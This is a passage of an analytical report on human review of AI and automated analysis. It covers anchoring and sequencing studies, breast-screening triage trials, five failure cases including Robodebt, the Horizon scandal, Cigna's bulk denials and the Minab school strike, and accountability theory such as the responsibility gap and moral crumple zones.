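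Radiologists who saw the AI's results immediately followed them more often than those who answered first, whether the AI was right or wrong. On the findings with the most reliable answers, those who saw the results immediately were right 96 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 62 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 94 and 66 per cent for those who answered first. Overall accuracy was 91 per cent with the AI first and 90 per cent with the radiologist first, a difference that chance could explain. The AI alone was 94 per cent accurate, so following it more often did no harm on average.

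A randomised trial of 70 doctors had a similar result. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave them diagnostic cases and a version of GPT-4 designed to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent when they answered first, again a difference that chance could explain. Doctors using ordinary reference sources scored 75 per cent, and the AI alone scored about 90 per cent. The AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the test closest to a decision about a patient.

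The trial also found that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers, so the second opinion it gave them often repeated their own. It had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but it could see that answer. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of the cases sampled from the doctor-first group. In a similar comparison where the AI had not seen a doctor's answer, the figure was 3 per cent.

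This problem is easier to fix than human anchoring, because software can give the tool the case without the analyst's answer. In Siddique's formula, removing the restriction on the tool's search raises the human-first total from 90 to 92 per cent. Everett and colleagues used a model that is now obsolete. Newer models may be better at ignoring the analyst's answer when told to, but withholding it is more reliable.

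A more recent trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, reports that unaided clinicians included the right diagnosis in their top three in 37.2 per cent of cases, clinicians with AI help in 57.5 per cent, and GPT-5 alone in 77.1 per cent. Clinicians rarely abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's, so their main problem was failing to adopt the AI's correct answers.

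Reviewers also treat a draft differently if they know a machine made it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that either a tool or another radiologist had already marked. Their final decisions were right 80.8 per cent of the time after the tool's reading and 85.0 per cent after a radiologist's, mainly because the tool raised more false alarms. But after accounting for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the tool. Reviewers corrected 19.1 per cent of errors when they knew whether a person or the tool had made the first reading, and 13.6 per cent when they did not. Labelling the source is a simple improvement, though it did not make up for the tool's worse first readings.

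### Time can reverse the answer

The experiment closest to written analysis is *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), which varied both when participants could use an LLM and how much time they had. The 393 participants acted as city councillors deciding how to respond to a settlement offer from a company that had contaminated the water supply. They read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay defending their decision. They earned points for valid arguments, references and judgements about sources, and lost points for mistakes.

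| Access to the AI | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given ten minutes did best if they had the AI from the start, but among those given thirty, the ones who began alone did better. The overall reversal was clear (p < 0.001), although the differences between individual groups at thirty minutes could be due to chance. The reversal fits the corrected version of Siddique's model, in which having the human go first loses its advantage if managers cut the time.

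People who began alone seem to have benefited more from extra time because they used it to add about two arguments to their essays that the AI had not given them. Those who had the AI from the start added almost none, even when they lost access to it after ten minutes and had twenty left. They also remembered less of the documents, which would make it harder for an analyst to answer questions about the work later.

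At thirty minutes, people who used the AI at the end scored the same as people who never had it, but their arguments were less one-sided. The gap between the number of arguments they gave for and against the settlement averaged 3.42, compared with 4.41 for people without the AI. Some who had written only objections added points in favour after consulting it. Heuer wanted competing hypotheses to provide this benefit, and here people got it from using AI late. The participants were members of the public. They used GPT-4o, and a current model might have improved their essays more.

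Outside text analysis, *When Should AI Follow?* (2025) also favours human judgement before machine search. In a small proof-of-concept test on predicting how share prices react to mergers, an expert chose a few relevant characteristics of each deal and the machine then searched for the best way to combine them. This worked better than letting the machine search broadly from the start, but a single test is weak evidence about other tasks.

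### Shared blind spots

If the analyst and the tool work separately, they can't copy each other's mistakes, but they can still make the same ones. Suppose an analyst misses 15 hazards in 100 and the tool misses 35. If their misses are unrelated, they will have about five misses in common, and together they will find about 95 hazards. If the tool misses everything the analyst misses, together they will find 85, which is no more than the analyst would find alone.

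An analyst and a tool can miss the same things for many reasons. The tool may have been trained on reports by engineers like the analyst, and both may rely on the same standards and published accident reports. Siddique points out that companies usually keep their incident databases private because of liability, so both may lack information about the failures that would correct them. In the chemical-plant case, an analyst and a tool that both relied on state media would agree about the overhaul, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

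Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of the problem in *Beyond AI advice*. They used ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They compared giving people AI advice with having a person and the AI judge each case separately. In the second arrangement, the answer stood if the two agreed; otherwise, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer broke the tie.

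Separate judgements were more accurate in all ten sets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. The reason lies in how each arrangement handled disagreement:

| When the AI disagreed with the first person | People with AI advice | Tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: chose its answer | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: rejected its answer | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer, even when the AI was right. Tiebreakers had no earlier answer to defend, so when the AI was right, they agreed with it twice as often. But when it was wrong, they disagreed with it less than half of the time. Automation bias cannot explain this, because they had not seen the AI's answer, but many people were misled by the same cases the AI got wrong.

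The arrangement still came out ahead because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. It needs a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Berger and colleagues simulated it by combining judgements that people had already made, so it has not yet been shown to work in a real office. It also performed worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons, all involving fake hotel reviews, where people alone did barely better than guessing and so were no help as tiebreakers.

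These results suggest choosing a tool partly for how its errors differ from the analyst's. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, researchers merged each tool's findings with those of the better of two radiologists, and only one of the three tools significantly raised the number of brain bleeds detected. That tool also detected the most bleeds by itself, so the study cannot show whether it helped because its errors differed from the radiologist's or because it made fewer of them. Merging findings can never lower the detection rate, but it can add false alarms.

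### Sending only some cases to people

Another approach is to let the tool go first and select the cases that need human attention. Suppose a tool is right in 9,500 of 10,000 cases, but in only 700 of the 1,000 where it is least certain. A reviewer who is right 80 per cent of the time would lower the total to 8,000 by replacing all of the tool's answers, but would raise it to 9,600 by replacing only the uncertain 1,000. If those cases are also harder for people and the reviewer gets only 650 of them right, the total falls to 9,450.

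The strongest real-world evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compared AI-supported screening with the usual reading by two radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

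Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 per cent without it, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). With AI support, cancers that appeared between screenings fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women. AusDoc's headline reports this as a 12 per cent cut, but plausible results range from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The trial therefore shows that AI support was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but it does not show that it was better. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports similar false positive rates with and without AI support, at 1.5 and 1.4 per cent. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports a 44 per cent reduction in reading work.

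A radiologist still read every mammogram in the Swedish trial. The trial therefore supports using a tool to decide which mammograms need a second reader, but it did not test letting the tool clear women by itself. The AI also helped radiologists with the reading, so the improvement in detection may not have come from the sorting rule. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* similarly found that pairing an AI with one human reader of eye photographs, and sending disagreements to an arbitrator, reduced human reading with comparable accuracy in some settings.

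Sorting examinations can influence the reader before the reading starts. During the rollout described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could see in their worklists which examinations the AI had tagged as normal. Some read all of those together in the AI's viewer, then switched to other software for the rest, partly because the viewers did not work well together. A reader who opens a batch already labelled normal is no longer giving an independent opinion. Hiding the AI's assessment until after the reading would protect that independence, and the software could still assign examinations to readers.

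Sorting by uncertainty suits mammograms better than hazard analysis. Every mammogram exists before the tool scores it, but a hazard that the tool fails to identify gets no score and so can't be sent for review. Engineers could instead make their own list, have the tool make another, and examine every hazard that appears on only one of them. This would show them where the lists disagree, including cases where the tool gave a wrong answer with high confidence, but they would still miss any hazard absent from both lists.

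## What has happened when machine analysis was treated as authoritative?

In most of the best-known failures of machine analysis, the evidence that would have exposed the error already existed. The people in charge did not look at it, could not see it, or ignored it when someone pointed it out.

Of the five cases below, only the first, a false intelligence report about a ship, began with an error by a language model. The others involve an averaging formula, an accounting system, a rule for matching medical codes and an out-of-date database of military targets. In each of them, people acted on a computer's output or records as if an expert had just checked them.

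### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report stated that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) that the claim came from a chatbot's mistake. The table below shows the sequence of events, taken from *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), and the people who could have intervened. The right-hand column is partly inference, because the command has not described its review process.

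| What happened | Who could have stopped the error |
|---|---|
| An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest. It combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. | The analyst, by comparing the answer with the source material |
| The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. | The analyst, or a supervisor who had to approve the report |
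| The report circulated within the military. | Any reader who asked how the analyst had identified the cargo |
| Aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board. | The planners, by asking for the underlying intelligence first |
| Officials examined that intelligence and halted the operation. | These officials did stop it |

The second step, putting the finding into a standard format, probably caused much of the harm. This is clerical work, and AI may have done it perfectly. But military readers associate that format with analysis by a trained person, and Schuler reports that it apparently made the flawed finding look like a conventional intelligence product. Officials discovered only at the last moment that AI had helped to produce the report, which suggests that nothing in it made this clear. A note on where the cargo identification came from might have prompted an earlier check.

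The story rests on four anonymous sources. According to extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four described plans to intercept the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and one other source said that military planes were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The second claim is an untestable opinion about what China would have done.

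CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to its questions, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately answer AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Days later, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate and to look for similar undisclosed failures. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the senators cited public reports and released nothing that independently established the failure. Their letter is therefore not a second confirmation.

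Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the episode an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but Keating also notes that the public does not know exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials found the mistake. The analyst may have trusted the answer too much, had no time to check it, or passed it on expecting someone else to check. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers who never questioned their sources existed long before AI. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the information came from.

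### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated calculation to demand money from people who had received welfare payments. In findings published in July 2023, a royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed income for a whole year or period of employment. When the two sets of figures did not match, government staff used to investigate, for example by asking an employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves. If they did not reply, or could not produce payslips that might be several years old, the system divided the income equally between the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

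Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job and earns nothing in the other half. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The person claims only while out of work:

| Per fortnight | In work (13 fortnights) | Out of work (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
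| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$100 |
| **Apparent overpayment** | **None** | **A$450** |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850. The person would be told to repay most of the A$7,150 they had received, although they had reported everything correctly and owed nothing. The average is correct, since A$26,000 spread over 26 fortnights is A$1,000. The mistake is to infer that the person earned that amount in every fortnight. That inference works for someone with a steady wage, but many people claim benefits because their income is not steady.

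Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had the first chance to stop this in late 2014, when they advised that calculating debts from averages might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 cabinet proposal nevertheless stated that the scheme needed no new legislation. Anyone preparing or approving that proposal could have insisted on resolving the legal question first.

Compliance officers knew how irregular casual work was and could have caught individual errors, but the scheme removed most of their investigations. Some of them objected. In many cases, only recipients were left to check the calculation, and they lacked the officers' training and powers to obtain records. If a recipient did not respond, the department treated the silence as support for the calculation.

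People who appealed sometimes won. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The tribunal did not normally publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal, so the ruling helped one person but set no precedent. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also examined the scheme in 2017 but did not settle whether it was lawful. In 2018, an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that the scheme was unlawful, but the department never asked for a final version.

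The government stopped basing Robodebt debts on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was invalid. When the same court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful demands at about A$1.76 billion, made to around 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid back A$751 million. Robodebt replaced human analysts rather than supporting them, but better reviewers later in the process could not have fixed it, because an officer approving each averaged debt would also have needed the missing payslips.

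### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, recorded transactions at British post offices and calculated how much cash each branch should hold. When a branch had less, the Post Office generally held the sub-postmaster who ran it responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

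Jo Hamilton, who ran a Post Office branch in a Hampshire village, has said that she called the Post Office helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000 and that it doubled as she followed the instructions. The Post Office charged her with stealing £36,000. She pleaded guilty to false accounting in exchange for the Post Office dropping the theft charge. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021.

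Several groups could have broken the chain between a figure on a screen and a criminal record:

1. Helpline staff could have reported that branches across the country had similar unexplained shortfalls. Many sub-postmasters recall hearing that nobody else had the problem.
2. Fujitsu and Post Office staff could have warned the courts about known faults. Notes from 2010 describe a bug affecting about 40 branches, and also record a concern that news of it might affect current legal cases.
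3. Investigators could have looked for signs of theft, such as unexplained spending, instead of relying on the shortfall.
4. Prosecutors could have disclosed Horizon's error records to defendants. The Court of Appeal later found serious failures of both investigation and disclosure.

In July 2013, the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to tell courts about known bugs in Horizon. The Post Office brought few prosecutions after that, but did not pass Clarke's advice to the people already convicted. The High Court ruled in December 2019 that Horizon's bugs could create false shortfalls and had done so. In May 2024, Parliament passed a law overturning most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

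Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, which made it harder for them to catch the error. Once a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable. Sub-postmasters could rarely produce it, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 previously required the prosecution to show that a computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed it in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, argued that the requirement was impractical and that most computer errors were either obvious or due to bad data. Horizon's errors were often neither obvious nor due to bad data. A false shortfall looked just like a real one and could appear even when a sub-postmaster had entered every transaction correctly.

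The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence about reforming it. Abolishing it could force prosecutors to call experts for every text message or breath test. Keeping it for complex software leaves the defendant to find faults in a system that somebody else controls. Requiring the system's owner to disclose its error records before relying on its output would address that problem without creating much need for additional experts.

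A low error rate does not show that a particular shortfall is real, though the Post Office took reassurance from the vast number of transactions Horizon handled without trouble. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a week, and one balance in 10,000 shows a false shortfall. The 624,000 balances a year would then include about 62 false shortfalls. If 62 sub-postmasters also stole from their branches each year, a shortfall would be as likely to be a software error as a theft.

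### Cigna's bulk denials

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna nominally reviewed the machine's output. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported for the news organisation ProPublica, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case.

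The system, called PxDx, compared the code for a test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. Claims with matching codes could go through automatically. The system put the rest into batches for the company's doctors, who could refuse a whole batch as not medically necessary. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off 50 cases took about ten seconds and did not involve opening the patients' files.

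At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 reviews took 100 hours. At two minutes each, they would have taken 10,000 hours. Cigna's managers could have seen from their own figures that nobody was reading the files. They could then have stopped calling the process a medical review or hired the staff to carry one out. The doctors could have refused to sign. This is an unusually clear case of de facto replacement, because the reviewer had a medical qualification, legal responsibility and access to the file, but almost no time to read it.

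A patient's appeal was the last chance to correct an error. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, appealed the refusal of a $350 bill for a vitamin D test, and an outside reviewer eventually overturned the refusal. Most people do not go to that trouble over a modest bill. The reporters found an estimate in an internal document that only 5 per cent would appeal. At that rate, 285,000 of 300,000 refusals would go unchallenged, and a manager who counted only successful appeals as errors could believe that the system was highly accurate.

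Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx sorted claims by a simple method that did not involve AI, that it covered a limited number of low-cost tests and procedures, and that it sped up payment to doctors. The company also said that the check happened after treatment and so did not deny anyone care.

This reply is partly persuasive, because matching two codes is not AI and a good list of codes could produce the right answer most of the time. The reporting also did not measure how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong, so it does not show that slower reviews would have changed most of them. But the reply does not explain how a doctor could judge medical necessity in 1.2 seconds, and a patient who has already had the test may still have to pay for it. Patients sued in California in 2023, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue.

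### The strike on a school in Minab

The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, differs from the other cases because an analyst had apparently noticed the relevant change years earlier. American missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the conflict. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) stated that American investigators had attributed the attack to a "targeting error".

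The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes how the US military's misclassification of a building as an Iranian naval facility went uncorrected. In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, which was built in the 1980s and still relied heavily on manual entry, and the information never reached commanders.

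Staff reviewed the building several times after that but never corrected the database. The New York Times reported that the images used were seven years old. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, could have connected the two systems or finished the replacement, which was years behind schedule. In 2020, Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, had pointed out long-standing problems.

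Commanders had a last chance to verify the intelligence behind the target, because American procedure lets them ask for an extra check. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping that check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI programme, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

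According to CNN's account, which Vaso Sgourdou (2026) summarised for HuffPost Greece, US personnel ignored warnings about old information in the target database. This is compatible with the story of the missing note, because commanders could have known that the database was generally unreliable without knowing that one entry was now a school. If so, the general warning gave them a reason to check every target, and a better link between the systems would have helped but would not have been the only remedy.

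How much AI contributed is disputed. American forces were using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that included Anthropic's Claude model. Keating reports that Maven enabled the military to strike 1,000 targets on the first day, but says its role in selecting the school is still in question. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that an internal Pentagon review blamed excessive reliance on AI, along with outdated intelligence and satellite images. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds staffing cuts to these causes. The headline, from a partisan newsletter, therefore overstates the findings, in which AI is one cause among several.

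The Pentagon had not published that review when Bloomberg described it. An independent investigation had begun in March, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported in July that its results were still unreleased. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes pressure from Congress that month to publish them. Until the Pentagon publishes them, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven recommended the school, ranked it among other targets or merely displayed an entry that people had already approved.

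If AI mattered, it was most likely because of its speed. If a careful check takes three hours, checking 1,000 targets takes 3,000 hours, or a working week for 75 people. A tool that produces targets faster than analysts can check them makes old data more dangerous, even if the tool works as designed. But planners could have checked fixed buildings months before the war, and Central Command did review targets in advance.

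Similar mistakes happened long before this kind of software existed. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA misidentified the building and the military's databases did not show the embassy's current location. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the target before the attack, but it went ahead. Minab is therefore weak evidence that analysts would have done better without AI.

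The case may even support automating more of the work of checking targets. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. According to Keating, Palantir has since changed Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. That could catch an outdated entry if the system can find newer evidence. It would not have found the analyst's note, which was in a database that Maven was not connected to.

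### What the cases share, and what they leave out

In all five cases, the meaning of information changed as it passed from one person or system to another. Organisations treated a chatbot's answer as an intelligence report, an average as a debt, a shortfall as a theft, unmatched codes at Cigna as a medical judgement, and an old database entry as a current military target. The people who acted on these conclusions usually didn't see the evidence, and nobody in between had clear responsibility for checking that the new meaning was justified.

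In Robodebt, Horizon and Cigna, finding mistakes was largely up to the people harmed by them. They had strong reasons to object but lacked payslips, error records or the time to appeal. The ship's crew and the children in Minab could not object because they did not know about the analysis. Letting people challenge a result is therefore a poor substitute for checking it before it takes effect.

Automation bias explains only part of what happened in these cases. Robodebt was expected to produce large savings, the Post Office had a reputation to protect, and faster reviews saved Cigna money. When officials ignore a warning because acting on it would be expensive, somebody needs the power to make them act, and training them not to trust computers too much won't solve the problem. This raises the question of who should be accountable for the result. The ship report looks more like an ordinary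 failure to check, although so little is known about the analyst that even this is uncertain.

The cases cannot show how often machine analysis goes wrong, or whether people would have made fewer mistakes. They are famous because they caused, or nearly caused, great harm. Suppose one agency's tool makes 1,000 dangerous errors and reviewers catch 999, while another agency's tool makes one, which its reviewers miss. Each agency has one scandal, so a newspaper reader could not tell that the first has good reviewers and a bad tool, while the second may have the opposite.

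Errors that reviewers catch rarely become public, because a corrected draft is not news and a secret agency has little reason to publish it. The false ship report is the only one of the five that officials are known to have stopped before it did harm, and it became public because four people spoke to journalists.

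## What does accountability require when a tool has done the analysis?

When people act on a tool's wrong analysis, somebody should have to explain why they relied on it. The reviewer who signed the analysis is the easiest person to ask, but may have had no way to find the error. The people who chose the tool, set the reviewer's workload and knew about earlier mistakes often had more power to prevent it. They have to be accountable too, and they need to have kept records that let an outsider check their answers.

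### What accountability means

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about the European Union, contains a widely used description of accountability as a duty to answer to a body that can question, judge and impose consequences. Bovens calls whoever must answer, such as an official or an agency, the "actor", and the body, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor, the "forum".

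The consequences can be informal. An ombudsman often has no power to punish an agency, but can publish criticism that leads parliament to put pressure on a minister. Bovens argues that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. Publishing a tool's code or accuracy figures is therefore not enough for accountability, though it may help a forum ask better questions. Control also differs from accountability, because a manager who can switch off a tool may never have to explain leaving it on.

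Being accountable for a mistake is also different from having caused it. Suppose a tool accepts the false overhaul announcement as true, and an intelligence agency misses the hidden chemical plant. The foreign government helped cause the mistake but owes the agency no explanation. The agency's head may never have heard of the case, but a parliamentary committee can still demand an explanation from them.

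Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty under the law. A company can settle a lawsuit without explaining anything to the public. An intelligence chief, by contrast, may have to resign over a bad assessment that broke no law.

A language model's ability to answer questions about its analysis does not make it accountable. Its explanation is another output that somebody has to check, and withdrawing the model penalises the people who own or depend on it.

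### From the definition to the office

Bovens's article is not about software, but each part of the definition implies a practical requirement for machine-assisted analysis:

| Part of the definition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| An actor | A named owner with real power to reject the tool's output |
| A duty to explain | Provenance for each claim |
| Questioning | Reasons that an outsider can test |
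| Judgement | A way for affected people to contest the result |
| Consequences | Penalties or changes that reach whoever could have prevented the error |

Owners need time as well as formal authority. A reviewer with 60 cases in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If accepting the tool's answer takes one click and rejecting it takes a ten-minute form, one rejection takes longer than the reviewer has for a whole case. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) recommends making disagreement easy and requiring doctors to confirm an AI recommendation explicitly before it enters a patient's record.

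An example from Gitau's own field shows why provenance has to cover the details. A diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, depends partly on whether plasma cells make up at least 10 per cent of the cells in a bone-marrow sample. Suppose a tool examines 500 cells and labels 52 of them as plasma cells, or 10.4 per cent. If its confidence was only 52 per cent for three of those cells, relabelling them would leave 49, or 9.8 per cent. Someone who sees only the total can't tell that the result depends on three uncertain labels. If the record includes each cell's image, the tool's confidence and any changes the pathologist made, another pathologist can find and re-examine those three cells.

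For written analysis, the equivalent is a link from each claim to its source and a note of whether a person or a tool wrote the claim. An outsider can test a tool's stated reason by checking it against evidence other than the tool's own explanation. If a tool gives the overhaul announcement as its main reason for ruling out a hidden plant, an inspector can remove the announcement and rerun the analysis. If the conclusion stays the same over several runs, the announcement was probably not decisive.

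To contest a result, people need to know it exists, see the evidence and reach someone who can change it. A successful challenge should also lead the organisation to check similar cases. Otherwise it may help only one person, as Terry Carney's ruling against Robodebt did. Where secrecy keeps people from knowing about an analysis, an inspector with access to the files has to ask questions for them.

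Punishing reviewers for only one kind of mistake can do harm. A reviewer who gets into trouble for accepting a tool's errors, but never for overturning its correct answers, has a reason to overturn the tool too often. If reviewers instead have to defend every override but never an acceptance, they have a reason to accept everything.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody who can fairly be blamed. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose what to do.

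With ordinary products, the instructions determine who is in control. If you burn down your house while using a candle normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that learns during use disrupts this arrangement because its behaviour comes to depend on experience that the manufacturer could not foresee. The operator cannot predict that behaviour either.

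One of Matthias's examples is a tool that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. It very rarely misses a cancer, but it sometimes finds one in a healthy person. The programmers sensibly accepted some false alarms because they are less dangerous than missed cancers. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame the programmers for one patient's false diagnosis if everyone knew the tool's limits beforehand. Having a pathologist check every result is not a solution, because the tool is for places that have no pathologist.

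Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides responses to responsibility gaps into three camps: those who doubt that the gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who are worried. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* belongs to the first camp and rejects the assumption that technology creates a gap. Kiener (2025) argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. In the lung-cancer case, they might include the company that sold the tool, the ministry that bought it and a clinic that gave patients the result without arranging a second test.

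Matthias anticipates part of this reply, pointing out that a good success rate does not rule out a particular error. That is true, but people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing exactly what will happen. A driver who speeds past a school is responsible for the danger without knowing which child might step into the road. Matthias also allows that manufacturers might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly warning of its dangers. Many of today's analytic tools are also easier to control than the machines Matthias discussed in 2004, because an organisation can keep using one fixed version and test it on thousands of cases.

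In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but welcomes some of them, because machines could relieve people of agonising choices. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two dying patients might be glad to let a tool choose. This could spare the doctor lasting guilt, but the family of the patient who died could still reasonably ask why the hospital had adopted that tool and its criteria.

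The hospital could answer them even if nobody were morally to blame. It could explain its choice, submit to an inquiry, pay compensation and change the criteria. A gap in moral blame therefore need not prevent accountability, provided someone has the power to make the organisation answer. Matthias's own emphasis seems to have moved in this direction. The Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

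### Blaming the nearest person

An organisation under pressure to hold someone responsible may choose whoever worked most closely with the tool. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. An operator who serves as a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a system they barely controlled.

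Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor core, and the readings the operators relied on were misleading. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

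Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault, and because the operators had no way of seeing that the machine had malfunctioned.

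The Horizon scandal suggests that people can be blamed for a software fault even when they could not see it, as the sub-postmasters could not. Protecting them probably depends more on access to the error records, and on an investigator willing to use them, than on how visible the fault was to the operator.

It is fair to blame reviewers for errors that they had the time, information and authority to catch. The Cigna doctors are a harder case because they had no time to catch a wrong refusal, but knew that they were signing medical decisions without reading the files. It is fair to hold them accountable for signing and the managers accountable for the process.

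### Rules that require a reviewer

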